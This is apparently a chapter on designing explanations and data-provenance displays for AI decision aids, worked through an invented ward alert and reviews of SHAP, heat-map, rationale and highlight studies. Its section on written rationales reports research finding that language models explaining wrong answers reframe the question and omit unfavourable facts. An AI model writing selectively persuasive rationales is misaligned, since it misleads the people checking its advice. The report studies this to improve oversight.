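In two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from letting people call up extra information when they wanted it, compared with giving everyone the simpler display or everyone the fuller one. In the vehicle task, participants who had the choice called up the fuller display on 41% of missions.

Students varied widely in how often they chose the fuller display. In the first experiment, 12 of 73 students never chose it and four always did. In the second, 21 of 88 never chose it and 12 always did. On average, students had rated the missions where they chose it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the missions where they didn't 3.9. Raising the financial penalty for mistakes made no clear difference, as students chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

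This result does not settle whether adjustable detail helps. The fuller display did not clearly improve d′ in these two experiments even when everyone had it, so the option to request it had little to add. The aid was also right 80% of the time, and people might ask for more detail from a less reliable one. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who could request detail did so 68% of the time. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately.

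Students asked for detail when a mission looked hard, but how hard a mission looks is a poor guide to whether the aid has made a mistake. A mission that depends mostly on travel time looks easy, yet the Recommender could still have missed rain that slows the faster vehicle. Students could notice the missing rain symbol only by opening the detailed display. Optional detail therefore suits background material, while anything that might reveal a mistake should be on the screen from the start.

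### A rule for choosing

Taken together, these experiments support a fairly strict rule, which is to keep an item only if it could change the decision. A designer can test this by naming two values of the item that would lead the nurse to do different things. Among the items that pass, the best are those that reveal the aid's typical errors, such as an input that it left out. Here is how some candidates for the invented alert would fare:

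| Item | Could it change what the nurse does? | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| "Breathing rate up from 16 to 24", beside the graph | Yes. A sudden jump to 24 might mean a loose sensor | On the alert |
| "Surgeon saw her at 13:45. Model does not use this" | Yes. The nurse could phone the surgeon first | On the alert |
| "4 in 10 patients flagged like this get worse by tonight" | Only if the figure differs between alerts and sometimes falls below one in ten | Training, if it is always 4 in 10 |
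| "Highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning 90% or 60% | No. The nurse would go either way | Leave it out |
| The weights of all 60 inputs | Not in 15 seconds | Training and review |

The rule removes one of the three SAT lines from the alert, unless the model can produce a different forecast for each patient. A line about the surgeon's visit replaces it. The software can show this line without detecting its own mistake. Developers know which parts of the record the model uses, so the screen can list recent entries from the other parts.

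To find the model's typical errors, a hospital would have to review its past alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff went through 100 false alerts and found that in 30 of them, a recent treatment or doctor's visit that the model did not use explained the readings. With about 19 false alerts a day, a line listing such events could prevent at most six wasted visits a day. A ten-word line would take the nurse about two and a half seconds to read on each of about 31 daily alerts, or a little over a minute a day. Staff should also review the correct alerts, because the same line might persuade the nurse not to visit a patient who needs attention. For example, a patient whom the surgeon saw at 13:45 can still be getting worse at 14:10.

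Staff can also help identify what information might change a decision. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which includes the navigator experiment, van de Merwe observed 11 navigators and interviewed them about how they avoid collisions, then developed the displays in workshops with five. Nurses could describe the last few alerts they ignored and what information they had that the model lacked.

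There is less evidence for preferring items that reveal errors than for the rest of the rule. The charts in the vehicle task also revealed errors, yet students still accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice. But they had to compare a map with a chart and notice that something was missing. A line naming the missing input would spare them that comparison, as the route drawn through a wall did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes. If the review of false alerts finds no common cause that a short line could name, a larger graph of the vital signs would be a better use of the space.

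## Choosing a form that can be read and checked quickly

Suppose the hospital has decided that the alert for the woman in bed 12 should give her breathing rate and blood pressure as reasons. The designer still has to choose how to present them. The same model output could appear as a ranked list of numbers, a coloured patch on a chest X-ray, a set of similar past patients, a paragraph from a language model, or a highlighted line from the ward notes. These forms differ mostly in how much work they take to check. The times below are rough estimates based on the nurse's time budget, which allows five seconds for one graph, 30 seconds for a full set of vital signs, and a quarter of a second per word.

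| Form | How the nurse would check it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked contributions | Compare each listed reading with its graph | 5 seconds per reading |
| Heat map on an image | Look at the coloured patch, then at the rest of the image | A few seconds for the patch, much longer for the rest |
| Three similar past patients | Open each record and compare the vital signs | 90 seconds |
| Written rationale of 90 words | Read it, pick out the facts, and find each one in the record | 23 seconds to read, plus 5 per fact |
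| Highlighted line in a 100-word note | Read the line, then the note around it | 4 seconds for the line, 25 for the note |

In 15 seconds, the nurse can check two or three readings or one highlighted line. The other forms would take longer to check properly.

### What explanations add on average

Experiments on accuracy give a designer little reason to prefer one form over another. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories, such as genuine or fake. The effect sizes are standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between individuals.

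| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, compared with no aid | 0.52 |
| AI advice with an explanation, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| – in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – in studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| – in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – for ranked contributions and heat maps | 0.11 |
| – for similar past cases | 0.07 |
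| – for "what if" changes to the inputs | −0.02 |

The average person with an explained recommendation did better than about 70% of people working alone (an effect of 0.52) and about 54% of people who saw only the recommendation (an effect of 0.09). Most of the benefit therefore came from the recommendation itself.

Haag tested whether risk of bias and type of explanation changed the effect of adding an explanation. Risk of bias rates how likely it is that flaws in a study, such as unclear random assignment, distorted the result. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and without the four rated high-risk, the effect fell to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference.

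The meta-analysis covered only accuracy, so it can't show whether one form is faster than another. It also grouped bar charts with heat maps, although people check them in very different ways. Haag suggests that a display's fit to the task is what matters. That is plausible but hard to test with pooled data, because few of the original studies measured fit.

Positive results may also be partly due to the choice of AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most earlier successes came from experiments where the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy. In the paper's own experiments, which used tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong.

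### Ranked contributions

A ranked list scores each input by how much it moved the model's output. The best-known scores are SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For each patient, they add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction.

Suppose a model uses only breathing rate and blood pressure. To work out what it would predict from the woman's breathing rate alone, the software keeps her breathing rate, fills in other patients' blood pressures one at a time, and averages the results. The predictions might look like this:

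| Readings taken from this patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Breathing rate only | 14% |
| Blood pressure only | 8% |
| Both | 30% |

If the software adds her breathing rate first, the risk rises by 10 points, from 4% to 14%. If it adds her breathing rate second, the risk rises by 22 points, from 8% to 30%. The SHAP value for breathing rate is the average, 16 points. Blood pressure adds 4 points when it goes first and 16 when it goes second, for an average of 10. The two SHAP values add up to 26 points, the difference between 30% and 4%. With more inputs, the software averages over all possible orders or a sample of them.

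The nurse can check that the breathing rate is 24, but not that it should count for 16 points, because the 16 describes the model rather than the patient. The 16 is also easy to misread as the number of points by which a normal breathing rate would lower the woman's risk. In this model, swapping in other patients' breathing rates would lower the prediction by 22 points, and treating her might have a different effect again.

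A misleading list of SHAP scores usually looks as tidy as a good one. If a loose sensor reported 24 breaths a minute instead of 16, breathing rate would still get 16 points, because SHAP takes the inputs as given. Two inputs that carry nearly the same information may share the credit, so neither looks important. The most useful warning sign is a high score for an input with no medical reason to matter, such as the time of day a test was ordered.

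*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP values on 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw a short chart of SHAP values. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong on half of the cars. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without its advice.

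Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects on how often people switch to wrong answers. The SHAP chart made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. But among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to similar degrees, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these switches. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

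This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers randomized who saw the SHAP chart, but not people's attitudes, so people already inclined to trust the AI may have rated it more transparent. The direct correlation between seeing the chart and switching to wrong answers was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance with 200 people.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. One method, occlusion sensitivity, covers each part of the image in turn and records how much the output changes. The reader can quickly judge whether the coloured area contains what the AI found. But the map doesn't show what the AI found there, and an area the AI overlooked stays uncoloured.

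Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would reveal a deliberately flawed model. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an alert reader could have noticed that something was wrong.

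Few clinicians seem to have noticed the model's bias. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heat map and 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Unbiased advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without a heat map and 4.4 points with one.

Doctors may not pay more attention to an explanation when the advice is dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward as they prescribed treatment before and after seeing an AI recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations that came with them. Their ratings of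 how useful an explanation was also didn't match how long they had looked at it. So a hospital that asked staff to rate the explanations would learn little about whether anyone used them.

Heat maps have not done much better since. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first study, 27 people answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a heat map or a written rationale. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer and was 49% with the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

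In a second study, 100 people each attempted ten puzzles, either alone or with an AI that was right on six. People working alone got 25% right, and the four groups with an AI got between 54% and 61%. Adding heat maps, written rationales or probabilities for each answer did not clearly beat showing the AI's answer alone, though with only 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Cohen and colleagues afterwards used one group's answers to calculate what would have happened if the system had used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise. That rule would have scored 69.5%, better than any of the displays.

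Expertise probably helps somewhat. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. But a biased model still misled the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

### Similar past cases

Instead of giving a reason, an alert could show past patients whose readings resembled the woman's and what happened to them. This may feel natural to clinicians, who often reason from patients they remember. But the evidence for it is thin. Haag estimates an effect of 0.07 compared with AI advice alone, with a plausible range of −0.14 to 0.27.

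To check such an explanation, the nurse would have to decide whether the past patients are similar in the ways that matter. Three patients may match the woman's breathing rate and blood pressure because the model uses those inputs. But all three may have had pneumonia, while she has just had bowel surgery.

A set of accurate cases can still mislead if the software chooses unrepresentative ones. If 16 of the 40 most similar patients got worse and the alert shows only three of those 16, the woman's prospects look much bleaker than the results for all 40 would justify. The alert could avoid this by stating "16 of the 40 most similar patients got worse."

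### Written rationales

Readers like explanations written in prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP values alone in 93% of cases. The stories also helped them understand the predictive model's reasoning better, but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

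Checking prose is slow because the reader first has to separate the facts from the argument. In a test in *Verify-and-Edit* (2023), two volunteers judged which of two written chains of reasoning was more factually consistent. They used a search engine for every question and took about a minute and a half on each.

A rationale can support a wrong answer without containing anything false. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models asked to explain a wrong answer often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the answer. A rationale for the woman in bed 12 could quietly replace "is she getting worse?" with "is she breathing fast?" and leave out that she had just walked back from the bathroom, so the nurse would have to notice what was missing.

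Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive writing does more harm. They asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a rationale that the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right, but the rationales still made them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and had no clear effect on accuracy.

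In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive rationales may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The timer started only after the text had finished appearing word by word, so any slowing was in addition to the time people spent reading as it appeared.

#### The MIT innovation challenge

A field experiment with real decisions found much the same. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, has people screen submissions before experts judge them in depth. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to judge 48 submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners decided whether each submission met a minimum standard, using both factual and subjective criteria. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4,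 or with such recommendations plus a written rationale.

Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those without it. Seeing a rationale made screeners 12 points more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendation to reject on grounds of opinion, where they had the least to check the rationale against. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission or rejecting it on factual grounds. Experts were influenced as much as everyone else.

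In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later paper on the same experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI made better decisions than screeners working alone, but rationales did not improve decisions further, even though they made people comply more. The researchers link the extra compliance to how persuasive each rationale was and how consistent it was across the criteria. They also found signs that rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that were unconventional but had high potential.

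A newer version of the study reaches a more negative conclusion about rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, by the technology journalist Heather Wright (2026), reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Rationales substantially increased the number of submissions that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also led to fewer "productive overrides", in which a screener rightly rejects the AI's advice.

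The first version of the paper gave a more hopeful account of overrides. Its mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on GPT-4's factual reasons for rejection overrode GPT-4 more often, especially when they saw a rationale. Both findings could be true if a few screeners read the rationales closely while most accepted them. Screeners who already disagreed may also have clicked more, in which case the clicking did not cause the overrides. The study judged decisions against the panel's opinion, which is a less firm measure than whether a patient got worse.

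#### Where written rationales helped

Cohen and colleagues found one task on which rationales clearly worked. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, which were right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
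| Rationale from ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale from a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's rationales did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the improvement did not come only from agreeing with the AI more often. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can compare each step of a rationale with the text. To check the alert model's rationale, a nurse would have to search the record it refers to.

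That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' rationales covered the same questions and helped much less. Readers rated the ChatGPT-5 rationales as clearer, and clarity may make a flawed step easier to spot. Each group had only 20 people, though, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

### Highlighted passages

Highlights could shorten the search by marking the words an answer relies on. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces highlighted chain of thought. The language model first repeats the question with its key facts marked, then writes its reasoning and marks each place where it uses one of those facts. Matching colours let a reader trace a number in the answer back to the question.

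To see whether this helps people, the researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
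| Right answers that students judged right | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers that students judged wrong | 55% | 72% |

The highlights saved students about a quarter of their time and helped them recognise right answers, but students who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the others. The group averages suggest that the highlights made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just readier to agree. The signal detection measure of this ability, d′, was about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without.

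Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. By these figures, highlights lead to more correct judgements only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, adding highlights to 100 answers would give about three more correct judgements and save 25 minutes, but readers would accept four or five wrong answers instead of about three. Individual students varied widely, and the answers came from 2024 models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

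A highlight shows that a number in the answer also appears in the question, but not that the model used the number correctly or used every fact it needed. In the hospital, a highlight might mark "patient drowsy" in a ward note while the next sentence, unmarked, records that she had just taken a sleeping tablet. The nurse would have to read the whole note to catch this, and the highlight encourages reading only the marked text. Always showing the sentences on either side could reduce the problem, though they would take a few more seconds to read.

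### One explanation, rewritten three times

Here is a 90-word rationale that a language model might write for the woman in bed 12:

> This patient's vital signs are consistent with early clinical deterioration. Her respiratory rate has risen significantly over the day, which, after recent abdominal surgery, raises the possibility of a developing infection or other postoperative complication. Her blood pressure is also lower than expected. Together, these findings suggest that she is likely to worsen without timely intervention. Prompt bedside review is strongly recommended, as similar patients have often needed intensive care admission.

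The explanation takes about 23 seconds to read, longer than the nurse has. It mentions two readings but gives no values or times for either, so the nurse would have to look up both. Words like "concerning" and "strongly" add pressure to agree without adding evidence, and "frequently" could mean one patient in ten or nine in ten.

The first rewrite replaces the descriptions with readings and times, and takes about ten seconds to read:

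> Breathing rate has risen from 16 at 08:00 to 24 at 14:02. Blood pressure was 98/60 at 08:10 and nobody has measured it since. She had bowel surgery two days ago. These changes could mean an infection. Please see her now.

This version shows that the low blood pressure reading is six hours old, a problem the 90 words hid. But it still includes details that don't help the nurse decide. The surgery is probably already at the top of the record, and a nurse who sees a fast breathing rate after bowel surgery will think of infection without help.

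The second rewrite uses ranked contributions, with the SHAP values from the two-input model:

> Risk 30%, average patient 4%. Breathing rate 24: +16. Blood pressure 98/60: +10.

This takes only about three seconds to read, but it is worse than the first rewrite because the nurse can't check the +16 or the +10, and it again leaves out the age of the blood pressure reading. More than a third of the rise in risk comes from that reading, which was taken at 08:10 but looks as current as the breathing rate.

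The third rewrite is slightly longer, at 20 words:

> Breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since 08:00, see graph. Blood pressure 6 hours old, normally hourly: measure again.

The nurse can read the line in about five seconds, which leaves ten for the graph beside it. The second sentence gives the nurse a reason to doubt part of the advice and something to do about it, such as phoning the ward on the way to ask for a new reading.

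Ordinary software could write this line by filling in a fixed sentence with values from the record, so the hospital wouldn't need a language model. The software couldn't reframe the question or add persuasive adjectives, but it could still show the wrong readings or copy an incorrect value from the record.

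## Showing where the data and the model came from

An alert can show "Blood pressure 6 hours old, normally hourly" only if the hospital's software stores the time of every reading. A full history of the data and the model would run to many pages, but the nurse in the invented hospital needs only the parts that cast doubt on this advice.

### What a full record holds

The best-known standard for recording where data came from is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes a history using entities (things, such as a blood sample or a file), activities (things that happen over time, such as a laboratory test) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). It defines fixed relations between them, so a program can start from any result and work back to the activity that produced it and the things that activity used.

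Suppose the invented hospital also runs a sepsis model with 60 inputs. One of them is lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of patients with sepsis. For an alert at 14:10, the history of that single input might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Used | Produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:10 | Drawing blood | – | Blood sample | Ward nurse |
| 05:55 | Laboratory test | Blood sample | Lactate result | Laboratory analyser |
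| 13:50 | Copying data | Lactate result | Database entry | Transfer program |
| 14:10 | Scoring the patient | Database entry and 59 other inputs | Alert | Sepsis model, version 3.2 |

A program that judged the lactate result's age by its latest time stamp would treat it as 20 minutes old, even though the blood was drawn nine hours ago. Separating the activities prevents this mistake, as long as someone recorded the time of the blood draw correctly.

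The usual document for a model is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a page or two to accompany a trained model. A card lists the developer and version, intended uses, training and testing data, performance measures, and known limitations. Mitchell and colleagues particularly wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them.

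Signing lets a hospital check that the file it is running is the model described on the model card, which the card alone can't show. The developer runs each model file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the fingerprints with a private key. The hospital recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does this for machine-learning models.

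A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer released, but not that the model works. The hospital can store the fingerprint with its own validation results and later use it to check that those results belong to the model now in use.

### Why nobody reads the record during a decision

An alert based on 60 inputs needs 60 histories like the one for lactate. The model's documentation would also take time to read. The US rule described below called for 31 items of information about each predictive tool. At ten words an item, that is 310 words, which would take the nurse about 78 of the 90 available seconds to read.

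A model card is the same for every alert from the same model, so a nurse who has read it once has little reason to open it again, even with time to spare, because it contains nothing new about the patient. The data's history does change from one alert to the next, but most of it is unremarkable. To notice the parts that matter, the reader has to know, for example, that nine hours is a long time for a lactate result but not for a blood group.

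Software can read provenance records well because comparing times, version numbers and lists of inputs is quick, repetitive work, but someone has to specify beforehand what it should look for.

### Reducing the record to its exceptions

The designer starts by listing the ways in which the record could make the advice wrong, and gives each one a test that software can run before it sends an alert:

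| What could be wrong | What the software compares | Possible line on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| An input is stale | Time of the sample or measurement, against a limit for that input | "Lactate 9 h old" |
| An input is missing | Inputs received, against inputs the model expects | "No lactate, model assumed normal" |
| Software inferred a value that nobody measured | Origin of each value | "Breathing rate estimated, not counted" |
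| Nobody has validated the model on patients like this one | Patient's age, ward and recent surgery, against the groups in the validation record | "Not validated after surgery" |
| The model has changed since validation | Fingerprint of the running file, against the validated one | None |

The last row has no line because a nurse can do nothing about a changed model. That message should go to whoever runs the hospital's AI systems, who could bring back the old version. Some other faults should also stop an alert from going out in its usual form. For example, if the model has lost half of its inputs, it is better to withhold the score and ask someone to look at the patient than to show a confident score with a short warning beside it.

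The next step is to find out which exceptions matter, by running the tests on past alerts. Suppose staff at the invented hospital review 100 sepsis alerts and find that 45 were true:

| Exception | Alerts with the exception | True among them | True among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test more than six hours old | 15 | 3 (20%) | 42 of 85 (49%) |
| Missing input | 20 | 9 (45%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
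| Estimated breathing rate | 40 | 17 (43%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Patient group without validation | 4 | 1 (25%) | 44 of 96 (46%) |
| Changed model version | 30 | 14 (47%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |

If the software showed every exception, the nurse would see 109 lines in 100 alerts. Three of the five types of exception make almost no difference to whether an alert is true, but the stale blood test makes a large difference. In this example, the line "lactate 9 h old" would appear on only 15 alerts, take about a second to read, and give most of the useful information in the record.

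Four alerts are too few to draw conclusions about patients the model wasn't validated on. The hospital could keep that line provisionally, on medical grounds, and count again after a few hundred alerts. The figure for stale tests is also uncertain, because 3 out of 15 is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 48%.

Even when the difference is large, the line may not change the decision. If a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as a wasted visit, the nurse should go whenever the risk is above 10%, so a 20% risk still justifies a visit. If a missed deterioration is twice as bad, the nurse should go only when the risk is above 33%, and the line would then keep the nurse away from those 15 patients, three of whom needed help.

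The line is more useful if the nurse has an option between going and staying. The nurse could phone the ward, ask for a fresh lactate on a bedside analyser, and see another patient while waiting a few minutes for the result. That would avoid up to 12 wasted visits, but three patients with sepsis would wait slightly longer. The better wording would then be "Lactate 9 h old, repeat it". In a hospital with no quick lactate test and a nine-to-one rule, the line does not meet the criterion from the section on choosing information, and belongs in the record for later review.

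Better still, the software could make the line unnecessary by asking the ward for a new blood test when a patient's score starts to rise and the last result is more than six hours old. The alert would then be based on a recent value.

There is some reason to be cautious about showing the age of data, because seeing the time of a report made people more complacent in Wright's convoy experiments. A line that appears only when the age matters and suggests what to do about it should be less ambiguous, but Wright did not test one.

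The full record should be one step away. Pressing "lactate 9 h old" should open the history of that result rather than the first page of the complete file. For review, the hospital should save a copy of the inputs exactly as the model received them, together with the model's fingerprint, the results of the tests, and what the nurse did. Laboratories correct results, so an alert that looks absurd a week later may have been reasonable given the result available at 14:10.

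Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which software helps decide whether the US insurance programme will pay for a treatment, shows why the record should include the human reviewer's decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes documents that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% had approval after human review. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals, a figure that can be calculated only from both sets of decisions.

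### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when a display presents an inferred value as a measured one. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system cut power to the valve so that it would close, but it stuck open.

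When a light for this valve went out on the control panel, the operators thought the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the control system was sending power to open the valve, and no instrument in the control room measured the valve's position. The plant's owner had added the light after an incident a year earlier, when the same valve opened and operators had no indication of it. The light was an improvement, but it also gave operators a reason to stop checking whether the valve was open.

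Cooling water escaped through the open valve for well over two hours. The operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency water supply because another gauge suggested that the system was too full. There were clues to the real problem. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings there. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on a panel out of sight of the main console. At 6:22 a.m. the operators stopped the leak by closing a backup valve in the same pipe. By then the top of the reactor core had lost its cooling water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

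In PROV terms, the light showed an activity (sending a command), and the operators read it as the state of an entity (the valve). A label such as "open command off, position not measured" might have prevented that reading. It would also have passed the test of changing the decision, since closing the backup valve was quick and had little downside. It's hard to be sure the label would have worked, because the operators also explained away a hot pipe and falling pressure. The US nuclear regulator later required plants to give operators a direct indication of whether such valves were open, which is a better remedy than any label.

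Software infers values far more often than a 1979 control panel did. A hospital model may fill in a missing lactate result with a typical value, treat a prescribed drug as given, or treat a patient as being in bed 12 because nobody has entered a transfer. The 1994 refinery explosion at Milford Haven, described in the section on alarms, also involved a false valve reading.

### The strike on a school in Minab

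On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than a hundred children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) gives about 120 children killed, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives at least 123. Various reports put the total death toll between 150 and 175.

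Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays reporting by CNN. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so accounts of the causes come from press reports that mostly cite unnamed officials.

The most detailed of these is a Bloomberg investigation, which Erfan summarises. Officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates its own text, which lists AI as one of four causes. Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike during the investigation.

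The AI in these reports is Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

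If the reports about old imagery are right, a stale input had terrible consequences here. But several different failures fit those reports, and public information doesn't settle which one happened. The date of the imagery may have been in the file but not on anyone's screen, which the reduction procedure could fix. Perhaps nobody had recorded when an analyst last confirmed what the building was, in which case no display could have shown it. Or someone may have seen a warning and gone ahead, since some press reports mention ignored warnings.

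Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each decision could have taken far longer, because many teams presumably worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. Still, a person who has a minute or two per target can't check the age of every image by hand.

For a nurse, a short warning about a stale reading is reasonable, because a wasted visit takes a few minutes. For an irreversible action that kills people, software should refuse to pass on a recommendation until a person has renewed the stale item. How old the data can be should also depend on what could have changed. A two-year-old photograph may be good enough to locate a mountain, but not to establish who is inside a building.

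### Short labels for clinical models

Hospitals and regulators have tried to shorten the record by putting a model's essentials on a label. Researchers at Duke University published the best-known example, Model Facts, in March 2020. It is a one-page label based on the printed information that comes with medicines, and Duke first made one for its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The label covers what the model does, how well it performed, how to use it, and when not to. The Sepsis Watch label included a warning against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because its developers had not trained or tested it there.

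A program can check whether a patient is in intensive care, so it could, for example, show that warning only for those patients. A printed label shows it to every reader, including the great majority for whom it makes no difference.

Anyone can adapt the Model Facts template. *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes a second version with extra fields to match US federal rules. Duke's account of the label's history includes no measurements of whether clinicians read it or make better decisions with it.

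The federal rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that certifies electronic health record software. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic lists these attributes, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how its developers validated it. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, adds that a developer could show the attributes directly, let users drill down to them, or link to them. A developer could therefore comply without putting any of this information on the alert itself.

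ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025. The agency wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by leading anyone to remove a deficient algorithm (Healthcare Dive, 2025). This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and few people had tried to measure its effects.

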